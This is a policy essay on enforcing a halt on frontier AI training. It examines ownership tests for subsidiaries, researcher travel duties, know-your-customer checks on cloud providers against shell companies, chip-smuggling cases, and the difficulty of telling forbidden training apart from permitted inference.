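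The law's effect is less well documented than its wording. Halliburton's exit from Iran doesn't show that the law works, since the company announced in 2005 that it would take no new work there and finished its last contracts in 2007, after years of bad publicity. In October 2020, though, the US Treasury announced that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, would pay about $4.1 million under the law because a Turkish subsidiary had sold some $383,000 of cutting tools that it knew were bound for Iran. Staff in Turkey had hidden the sales from Berkshire, which reported them once it found out. The law can therefore make a parent pay more than ten times the value of the goods for sales it didn't know about, which gives other parents a good reason to watch their subsidiaries. The case is weaker evidence of how the law affects a parent that wants its subsidiary to make illegal sales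 and helps to hide them.

The Iran law let parent companies escape the penalties by getting rid of the subsidiary or ending their business with it by 6 February 2013, the deadline given by the law firm Pillsbury. This made sense for Iran because Congress wanted American companies out of the trade, but it would cause trouble in a halt. If an AI company sold its foreign laboratory to a local buyer, the laboratory would still have its chips, its staff and a copy of the parent's models. A halt would have to deal with those before freeing the parent from penalties.

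The host country can also forbid subsidiaries on its territory to obey the parent country's law. In 2018 the European Union added the 2012 Act to a list of American laws that European companies may not obey without permission. If a German subsidiary of an American company then refused Iranian business, it could break European law, and if it accepted the business, it could expose its parent to an American penalty. A country that stayed out of a halt could pass a similar law to protect the laboratories on its territory.

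### What a 50% line catches

Section 218 combines a percentage test with a more open test of who is in charge. A newer American rule for the Entity List uses only a percentage. The list had an obvious weakness because a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to fix this. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. A company restricted because of its owners passes the restrictions on to the companies it owns. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, the rule was modelled on a similar 50% rule in Treasury sanctions. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't find out the size of the stake must apply for a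 licence. This is sensible, because otherwise a customer would gain by keeping its ownership unclear.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a deal with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime the older standard applies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), it restricts a listed company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. The United States thus closed a known gap and then reopened it as part of a trade deal. Governments in a halt would be tempted to do the same whenever the rules on subsidiaries annoyed an important partner.

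Even when a 50% rule is in force, whether it covers a subsidiary depends on how the owner arranges its shares. Suppose a company called Parent wants to control a foreign laboratory called Lab, and a halt uses one of the two American tests to decide whether Lab belongs to Parent. The table shows four arrangements, with A and B as companies between Parent and Lab.

| Who owns what | Parent's share of Lab's profits | 50% rule | Section 218 test |
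|---|---|---|---|
| Parent has 60% of A, A has 60% of B, B has 60% of Lab | 22% | Covered | Covered |
| Parent has 50% of Lab, and an independent partner has the other 50% and half the board | 50% | Covered | Covered only if Parent runs Lab in practice |
| Parent has 49% of A, and A has all of Lab | 49% | Not covered | Covered if Parent fills most of the board or directs Lab |
| Parent has 49% of A, A has 49% of B, B has 49% of Lab | 12% | Not covered | Covered if Parent directs Lab |

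In the first row, the 50% rule works well. Parent owns most of A, so A is covered, and coverage then passes to B and to Lab. A rule that multiplied the percentages would put Parent's stake in Lab at 22%, so Lab would not be covered.

The last row shows the weakness of the 50% rule. Suppose thousands of small investors hold the other 51% of A. Even if the holders of two-thirds of those shares vote, all against Parent, Parent wins by 49 to 34 and chooses A's board. That board votes A's shares in B and chooses B's board in the same way, and B's board does the same at Lab. Parent can therefore choose Lab's managers, though it is entitled to only about an eighth of Lab's profits. The 50% rule doesn't cover A or the companies below it, because Parent's share of A is one point too low.

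Section 218 can cover this arrangement under its third test, but only with evidence of who makes the decisions, such as board minutes, messages and hiring records. Much of that evidence would be at Lab, in a country with no duty to hand it over. An ownership percentage is easier to prove if the share register names the real owners. A halt could combine the two approaches by presuming control at a lower percentage, perhaps 25%, unless the parent shows that it has none. Many ordinary investors would then have to show that they lack control, though the burden would be lighter if the presumption applied only to companies that owned a covered chip cluster.

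### Headquarters, chips and models

The November 2026 chip rule applies based on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so adding subsidiaries in between doesn't help a company avoid it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires sellers and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries the rule targets. In the 49% chain, however, someone would still have to decide whether the largest shareholder counts as a parent without a majority.

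The test works differently for American companies. A subsidiary with an American ultimate parent is exempt from the rule's licence requirement for high-risk countries such as Malaysia, provided the exporter reports the shipment. This exemption makes sense for a rule aimed at China, since an American parent is some assurance that the chips won't end up with a Chinese company. But under a halt, the foreign subsidiaries of leading American developers would be among the first places to look for secret training, and the exemption would make it easier for them to get hardware. The American government would at least learn from the reports which subsidiaries had bought chips, which is more than most home states would know.

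Conditions on the chips avoid some of these arguments about ownership. The American rule still applies when the hardware changes owners. Morrison Foerster adds that it covers foreign-made machines that contain an American chip, however small the American part, as well as associated software and technology. A state that controls the technology can therefore apply its rules to a data centre whose owner has no other link to that state. This approach misses training on chips that the state never had a claim over. The present rule also does not restrict a subsidiary just because its parent company is American or French.

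Trained models are a bigger omission. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the parameters of certain AI models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. A parent company with a powerful model could send the parameters to a foreign subsidiary over a network, and the subsidiary could start post-training at once. A halt would have to require permission for that transfer, at least for models whose parameters aren't already public.

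### Duties that travel with people

Training also needs skilled people, and a state can still make rules for its citizens when they live abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, describes "do-not-assist" obligations that would follow people and organisations abroad, making it illegal for them to fund, host, supervise, teach, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the halt to do such work would risk arrest. The provision covers research, so a legislature would want to write the same duty for forbidden training runs.

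The United States tried something similar with chip factories in October 2022, when it barred Americans, whoever employed them, from supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese plants without a licence. Several equipment makers quickly withdrew their American staff. The rule worked on people who wanted to keep their citizenship and go home without fear of prosecution, but it did not directly apply to their Chinese, Dutch or Japanese colleagues.

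A halt with many members would cover far more of the workforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If the United States, China and most other countries with strong AI laboratories all imposed the duty, a subsidiary outside the halt would struggle to find experienced staff who could join it legally. But it wouldn't need many, because repeating known methods on rented or purchased chips takes less talent than inventing new ones. A small team might also use existing AI systems for much of the engineering.

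These duties are also hard to enforce on a researcher who never comes back. The host country would have to extradite the researcher, and states usually extradite only for acts that are crimes in both countries. Training a large model wouldn't be a crime in a country that had rejected the halt. The home state could freeze the researcher's assets or cancel their passport, but a company could offer enough money to make up for that.

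### When the company itself moves

Instead of staying at home, where its government can fine it, a parent company could move abroad. The best recent test is Butterfly Effect, the Beijing start-up that made the AI agent Manus. In July 2025 the company announced that it had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests two reasons for the move. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and a Singaporean company might find it easier to get Nvidia chips.

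China's Commerce Ministry began investigating the sale in January 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the main question was whether Manus's incorporation in Singapore had put the deal beyond Beijing's reach. In March officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money.

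The sale to Meta was undone anyway. On 11 August, Manus said it would operate independently again and delete some user data from the period after the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier investors bought the shares back from Meta, and that in October the company raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. An unnamed person close to the deal told the Singaporean newspaper that Chinese capital now dominated the ownership. The overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, the founders can travel again, and all 17 jobs the company advertised that day were in Beijing.

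Beijing got its way without having to win an argument about where Manus was based, because the founders were in China and Beijing had influence over investors such as Tencent that do most of their business there. If the founders, Xiao and Ji, had refused the invitation, Beijing would have lost the first of these advantages. Meta also had little to gain from a long fight. A company that moved to keep training would probably take its key people out first, and would be in no hurry to obey.

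Beijing took months to reverse the Manus sale, even though it was public. Shares can still go back to their previous owners after that long, but Manus staff had already been working inside Meta for months, and any knowledge they shared there can't be taken back. A forbidden training run would be even harder to undo, and it could finish within weeks.

Gordon thinks the case may lead Chinese founders to set up overseas from the beginning, so that there is no move for Beijing to object to. He points out that having headquarters in Singapore didn't solve the political problems of TikTok or the fashion company Shein either. But those companies wanted access to the American market, which gave Washington leverage over them wherever they were based. Washington wouldn't have that leverage over a laboratory that kept its model for internal use, because the laboratory wouldn't need access to any market.

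A halt could set conditions for leaving. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used to build superintelligence. Governments could similarly require companies to account for their chips, models and staff contracts before moving their headquarters or selling a foreign laboratory. A company could still found a new business abroad with new money, but it couldn't lawfully take what it had built at home.

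### The cost of keeping researchers at home

China has gone beyond rules about company assets and restricted the researchers themselves. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By September, the restrictions extended to spouses and children, and even short private trips required permission from Beijing, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor.

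Wider rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who break technology import and export rules. People who commit illegal acts abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). In the same article, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

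An exit ban can enforce a halt before a researcher leaves, while a do-not-assist duty depends on catching the person afterwards. But the ban also stops holidays, family visits, conferences and emigration that have nothing to do with AI. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, says that everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. The covenant allows exceptions that are necessary for purposes such as national security. A government that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would certainly claim that exception, but it would struggle to show that it needed to keep tens of thousands of people, and their children, in the country to stop a few from joining a secret project.

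Exit bans also tend to spread. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, which found that Chinese courts imposed such bans in about 136,000 verdicts in 2025, ten times as many as five years before. People often learn of a ban only when they try to leave. Before the new rules began, Beijing residents were discussing whether to get new passports, and an immigration agent was telling clients "the earlier the better", although the state-run Global Times said the rules merely tidy up existing ones. If a halt threatened to close the border to AI researchers, those who most wanted to continue their work would leave first, probably during the negotiations.

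A ban on foreign employment restricts people much less if it covers only work that would be illegal at home. Researchers could still live in any country and take any other job, including most jobs in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and controls shared among several countries. They also argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, which is a reason for some enforcement but doesn't show that exit bans are needed. A court could still stop a particular person from leaving if there was evidence that they planned to violate the halt, as courts do with other suspects.

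Governments could also make leaving less attractive. The MIRI team proposes paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, so a company outside the halt would have to offer more to recruit them. Paying a few thousand people would cost little compared with tracking chips, and nobody would need permission to travel abroad.

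## Can know-your-customer checks see through shell companies?

Rules about rented chips or foreign subsidiaries work only if somebody knows which company is on the other side of the deal. An AI company that wanted to keep training in secret could use a shell company to sign the contract, with directors and an address that nobody connects with AI. The usual defence is know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to find out who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the customer wants the service for. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, with mixed results, and researchers have argued since 2023 that cloud providers should too.

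### The name on the contract and the person behind it

A shell company has little or no business of its own. Most are lawful and exist to hold a building, a patent or a share in a joint venture. In many countries a formation agent, a firm that files the papers for a fee, can set one up within days. The shell is a legal person, so it can open a bank account, sign contracts and own other companies. Its directors may be nominees, people paid to be listed as directors while following someone else's instructions.

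The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. Each extra layer of ownership makes that person harder to find. If a Singaporean shell belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a trust in Panama, an investigator needs records from all three places, and a refusal from any one can end the search. The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011) found that 150 of the 213 large corruption cases it examined involved at least one corporate vehicle that obscured who owned the money.

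US rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. An AI developer could still hide behind a shell company whose shares really do belong to someone else, such as a former employee or a friendly businessman, who rents chips on the developer's behalf. The ownership papers would be accurate but wouldn't name the developer. A useful check therefore has to establish whom the customer is acting for as well as who owns it.

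### What a cloud provider would have to ask

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how bank-style checks could apply to rented chips. The table follows the paper's list of possible requirements and adds the main weakness of each against a shell company.

| Step | What the provider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number | A shell company has all of these |
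| Verify | Compares the papers with government registers | Many registers record whatever the company told them |
| Trace ownership | Gets the name, birth date, nationality and ID number of every beneficial owner | The named owner may be acting for someone else |
| Ask the purpose | Takes a short description of the planned work, and looks into anyone subletting the chips | The provider can't easily confirm the answer |
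| Watch for changes | Compares actual use with the contract and the stated purpose | The provider sees only its own chips |
| Report | Tells the government about customers that fit a high-risk profile | Somebody has to define the profile well |

The high-risk profile in the proposal is mostly about foreign adversaries. It includes names on US blacklists, board members with ties to a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from such a country. Another item, an unclear source of money, would suit a halt better. The provider could demand an explanation from the customer and cut off access if none came.

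The full checks would apply only to customers whose total use of computing power reached the level needed to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers could work out the total from customers' bills, without looking at anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending service at 100% if they hadn't completed the checks. They expected few borderline cases, because customers in 2023 tended to use either very little computing power or enormous amounts.

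A halt would set compute limits low enough that far more customers would come close to them, including many with no interest in building a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20 times the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training and 200 times its limit on post-training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers. They would protect models and infrastructure from theft and log who used how much computing power. They would also verify customers' identities and some of what customers report about their work, and enforce the rules by limiting or refusing service. The paper compares these duties with those of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes have to deny boarding.

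For enforcing a halt, customer records may be more useful than the initial identity check. A well-made shell might pass that check, but the log of its chip-hours would still exist if a former employee talked or a bank noticed something odd a year later. Investigators could then work backwards from the log to the company behind the shell. Providers would have to keep these records for years, even for customers that looked harmless at the time.

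### What governments did with the proposals

In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make providers of rented computing infrastructure verify their foreign customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to have a written customer identification programme.

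The department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the basis for the reports on training, but the 2021 order, with its identity checks, remained in force.

Even if adopted in full, the proposal would have been a poor fit for a halt because it covered only foreign customers. It would not have applied to an American AI company that rented from an American provider through an American shell company. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers at the frontier, and a halt would have to do so because the companies most able to break it are domestic.

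The chip rule of November 2026 requires customer checks too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects them to be "robust". The rule covers indirect as well as direct access to computing power, so a Chinese company can't escape it just by having a reseller rent the chips. Nine months before the rule, the law firm Morgan Lewis told data centres in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the government expected risk-based checks in return for access to controlled chips.

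Morrison Foerster explain that much depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the deal. US export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is very likely true. Officials may infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them, so a provider can't protect itself by asking no questions. But a provider that asks reasonable questions and gets convincing lies probably has no knowledge in this sense, and may have done nothing wrong.

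Providers also have a simpler task under the rule than they would under a halt, because they are looking for a link to certain countries. Under a halt, the hidden party could be from anywhere, including the provider's own city, so its nationality would not help the provider detect it.

### How often the checks fail

The best evidence on whether professionals ask the right questions comes from an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2012), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a confidential company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company formation agents in 182 countries. International standards require such agents to identify the real owner, normally with certified documents. The researchers varied the emails at random. Some purported to come from an ordinary businessman in a low-risk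 country, some from a customer whose profile suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

Of the agents who replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. An ordinary customer had to approach about 12 agents, on average, to be offered an untraceable company, while a customer who looked like a possible terrorist financier had to approach 17. So obvious danger signs made agents only somewhat more careful. Reminding agents of the international standard didn't improve their behaviour, and offering them extra money made it worse.

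Shells were also unexpectedly harder to get in tax havens, where a customer had to approach about 25 agents, than in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, where the figure was about 8. Tax havens had been under foreign pressure for years, while the countries applying the pressure had been lax about their own agents. This suggests that sustained pressure works, which is encouraging for a halt, but also that shells may be easiest to get in the countries leading it.

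The experiment is a limited guide to cloud providers. Offering a company by email is an early step, and some agents might have asked for documents later. A shell also costs perhaps a few thousand dollars, while a provider renting out hundreds of chips has more to lose and more reason to look closely. The same researchers later tested banks, which have compliance departments and face heavy fines, and reported that banks' responses to shell companies varied little with how risky the company looked. A government preparing for a halt could cheaply run the same kind of test on its cloud providers to measure how often their checks fail.

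Average compliance is also a misleading measure, because an evader needs only one careless seller. Suppose that one seller in 12 would accept an anonymous customer, and that sellers are careless independently of one another. A company that approached 20 sellers would have an 82% chance of finding at least one who would accept it. With five sellers, the chance would be 35%. In the experiment, a refusal had no consequences for the customer. If providers had to report suspicious requests as well as refuse them, approaching many sellers would become risky, because the careful ones could warn the authorities before the company found a careless one.

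In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said one proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at the same time. Buying a model's answers requires much less vetting than a contract for hundreds of chips, so the case is weak evidence of how easily a shell company could rent a cluster. It does show that a seller may miss a false identity at sign-up and still find the customer later by spotting accounts that behave alike.

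### Megaspeed and the limits of checking the buyer

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how quickly the ownership of a large buyer can become hard to follow. It was formerly 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The Thai news site Thairath Online reports that the group sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. It says her company sold the business in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell owned by a local man, Tan Yong Pong, and that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later.

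A check that stopped at the registered shareholder would have found a Singaporean citizen and no obvious problem. But Singapore's government has described Huang as a former chief executive, chairwoman and "key controller" of the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Someone willing to mislead the police is unlikely to be more truthful on a supplier's questionnaire.

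Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and it went on to become Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. This was reason to ask where the money came from, whether or not anyone was being honest. There can be innocent explanations, such as loans or advance payments from customers. But a supplier could have asked for them, and a lender or paying customer would have been a lead to whoever was really behind the demand.

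Officials have investigated Megaspeed but so far have made no finding of guilt. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 and was still investigating the company and six people in November 2026.

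Megaspeed had been a partner for about 19 months before Nvidia refused to sell to it. A few hundred chips could finish a banned run in a fraction of that time.

Megaspeed was also a cloud provider, so under a KYC scheme it would have been responsible for checking its own customers. Such a scheme also needs checks on who owns the providers, and the companies that sell them chips are the natural ones to do this. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, lists Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership. It also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy about 450 H100s at $30,000 each. That is far less than Megaspeed bought, but plenty for a secret cluster.

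### Super Micro and sellers who may not want to know

Know-your-customer checks rely on the seller wanting to know the truth about its buyers, and the Super Micro case raises doubts about that. The three defendants, including a co-founder of the server maker, allegedly began diverting its servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors also alleged that the conspirators set out non-working replicas of the servers for inspectors to find.

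One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. In US federal courts the formal judgment of conviction comes with the sentence, but a guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an indictment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, so the claims about what he knew remain allegations.

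If the prosecutors are right, asking the buyer better questions would have achieved little, because people on the seller's side already knew the answers. A large sale earns the salesperson a commission and the company revenue, so a compliance officer who blocks it is unpopular with both. Banks have the same conflict of interest. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce it. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

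Prosecutions suggest that the authorities do find some of these networks. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, the government has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration. But smugglers are thought to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and we can't tell from six investigations alone whether enforcement catches the big operations or misses most of them.

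### A customer spread over several providers

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers have long avoided reports by making several smaller deposits at different branches or on different days. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect companies to do the same with computing power by dividing a large project into smaller ones that each stay under the threshold.

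A provider can look for customers that split their computing among shell companies, for instance by checking whether two accounts share a director or a payment account. But it can't see what the same customer does at a competitor. Suppose a halt required a full check at 10^24 operations, or about 700,000 H100-hours. A company uses 250,000 hours at each of three providers, through a different shell company each time. Each provider sees a customer well below the threshold, but the company's total of 750,000 hours is above it.

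The need for fast links between chips somewhat limits how far a company can split one training run among providers. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster to chips spread across several data centres. Separate stages, such as pre-training and post-training, are much easier to place with different providers.

Pooling providers' reports would let someone add up the computing hours. Providers could share data with each other, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim think this is solvable, because US antitrust authorities have said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to be a problem. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

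That method would fail in the example above if the lists contained only customers' names, because the three shells have different names. The lists would have to include beneficial owners, bank accounts or other details that the shells share. After finding a common customer, the providers would still need a further calculation to add up its hours. Pooling therefore depends on ownership checks to show that the three small customers are related, and a provider that knows the true owner still needs pooling because it sees only a third of the work.

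It would probably be simpler for providers to report to a government agency, as banks do. Competitors wouldn't see each other's customers, and the agency could compare the reports with tax records, company registers and payments that no provider has access to. In finance, 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. A halt would need a similar exchange between the United States and China, but neither would want to give the other a list of who rents its computers. They might agree to exchange only the totals for owners who appear in both countries' records and exceed some limit.

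### Sellers, payments and registers

The case for know-your-customer checks in computing is partly that there are few sellers. In 2023 Egan and Heim thought only a few customers of a few large American companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, would reach their threshold. Orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars, and buyers usually negotiated them with a sales team, so a stranger could hardly place one unnoticed. Chips were also scarce, and customers had to reserve them in advance.

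These points are strong for a training run the size of GPT-4 but much weaker for a halt. At $3 per chip-hour, within the range that providers charged for an H100 in 2025, the 700,000 chip-hours for a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $2.1 million. Reaching the limit on post-training would cost about $210,000. Many ordinary companies spend that much on cloud services without attracting attention, and many more sellers can supply 80 chips than 10,000. But Egan and Heim note that developers also experiment before and during a project, so total use can be two to four times that of the final run. That would raise the cost of the larger project to between $4 million and $8 million and give providers more usage to notice.

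Payments are still useful evidence, because a shell company has to get its money from somewhere. A new company with no staff and no sales that spends $2 million on chips should attract questions from its bank as well as its provider. If the money came from an AI developer in a participating state, that developer would also have to explain the payment in its own accounts. But large developers spend billions of dollars a year and could disguise $2 million as a consulting fee or a small investment. The payment is easier to spot in the shell company's accounts, where it is the only money coming in.

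Ownership registers should make shell companies easier to trace, but the United States has sharply narrowed its own. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 most American companies, more than 30 million by the Treasury's estimate, had to tell its financial crimes unit who owned them. Egan and Heim, writing just before the requirement took effect, expected the register to reduce the risk from shells. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, the kind an American developer would find easiest to use as a shell. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

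Europe has kept its ownership registers but narrowed access. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that had opened them to the public. Banks and authorities can still consult them. Cloud providers don't have the same right as banks, so governments enforcing a halt would have to grant it or have a government office do the lookups. Registers can also be wrong if nobody checks what owners report. Britain opened a public ownership register in 2016 but didn't begin requiring owners to prove their identity until November 2025.

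Few organisations know how to train a powerful model, so a halt has fewer potential violators to watch than the fight against money laundering, where almost anyone could be the criminal. A government could keep a list of AI developers with their subsidiaries, directors, main investors and senior technical staff, and check every large renter against it. A shell whose director used to run a developer's data centres would be worth a visit even if its papers were in order. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks by a government team, which seems feasible while the number of large renters is small. The list would miss newcomers, and it would put people under suspicion because of where they once worked.

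### What customers would have to give up

The identity checks would collect home addresses, birth dates and government ID numbers for the owners of many companies. Thieves would want that data, as would governments interested in particular researchers. If the threshold were as low as a halt seems to require, universities and small start-ups would have to provide it too. Egan and Heim propose tiers, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones only above the threshold. That would help if the light checks required little more than a verified company and a payment account.

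KYC could also expose trade secrets, even though it doesn't need access to a customer's code or data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically difficult for them to look at a customer's work. But a record of chip-hours alone can reveal that a drug company has started a large project or that a start-up has run out of money, and a pooled database would hold that information for a whole industry. This is a good reason to send the data to an agency with legal duties of secrecy and keep it away from competitors.

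Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that complying with rules on financial crime, which include know-your-customer checks, cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Checks by computing providers would cost far less because they have far fewer large customers. The greater harm might be to honest customers whom providers turn away because checking them is too much trouble. Banks have often turned away charities and people from countries with a bad reputation for this reason.

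### Providers that are their own customers

Know-your-customer checks require a provider that is separate from the customer. Google, Meta and several other leading developers own the data centres in which they train. When Google trains a model on its own chips, no outside provider checks who the customer is, so Google doesn't need a shell company to hide its identity.

Egan and Heim suggest that companies with large in-house computing capacity should keep the same records as a cloud provider, though they think the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Heim and colleagues want rules that an AI company can't avoid by classifying its computing use as internal. They would apply the same principle to providers with close ties to a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI companies that rent chips from them. A provider that reported such a customer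 would lose both rental income and some of the value of its investment.

Internal records would help if someone outside the company could check them. A company that rents out some of its chips and uses the rest could attribute its own training to outside customers, and the totals would still add up. An authority could ask those customers to confirm what they had rented, much as financial auditors ask a company's debtors to confirm what they owe. But no outside customer can confirm what the company did during the hours it admits using the chips itself. The authority already knows who used the chips during those hours and has to find out what they were used for.

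## Can a forbidden training run be passed off as permitted work?

Most AI chips would stay switched on during a halt on training, because answering customers' questions, running scientific simulations and training models below the limits would still be allowed. A company could therefore carry out a forbidden training run in its own registered data centre, under its own name, and describe it as one of these permitted jobs.

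### Why permitted work looks like training

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model produces an output. The computer then works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters (the optimizer update). Inference consists of the forward pass alone, so every training run includes a lot of computation that is the same as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at twice the computation of the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. That ratio only helps an observer who knows how much text the chips have processed, because a month of heavy inference can use more electricity than a month of light training.

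The size of the cluster doesn't show whether it is being used for training either, because a popular AI service can keep many thousands of chips busy. Developers also use inference to make training data, by having an existing model write problems and answers and then training another model on them. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. Whoever drafts the halt would have to specify whether these uses of inference count towards the training limit.

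Small approved runs are harder to deal with because they really are training. The MIRI draft lets a company train without reporting if the run stays under 10^22 FLOP. An observer who detects training on a cluster still doesn't know whether the run is a lawful small one or part of something larger. A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP add up to the banned total of 10^24 if each continues from the model the last one produced. So inspectors need to know which model each run started from and how much computation had already gone into that model.

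*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computation during inference. A halt that limited only training would not prevent that improvement, even if every company obeyed it.

### The exemption for recommender systems

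The American rule of November 2026 on chips rented to Chinese companies already has an exemption of this kind, for "commercial recommender systems". These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

That is a sensible reason to exempt them. But companies train recommenders too, often on large clusters, and retrain them as users' tastes change. Some newer recommenders use the same type of neural network as language models. The exemption therefore depends on what the training is for, which the hardware doesn't reveal.

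ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommenders, in TikTok, and also develops advanced AI models. If it rents several thousand chips in Malaysia for video recommendations, the data centre's operator can know exactly who the customer is without knowing which part of the business will use the chips. The rule is only weeks old, so there has been little time for anyone to abuse the exemption or for officials to find out.

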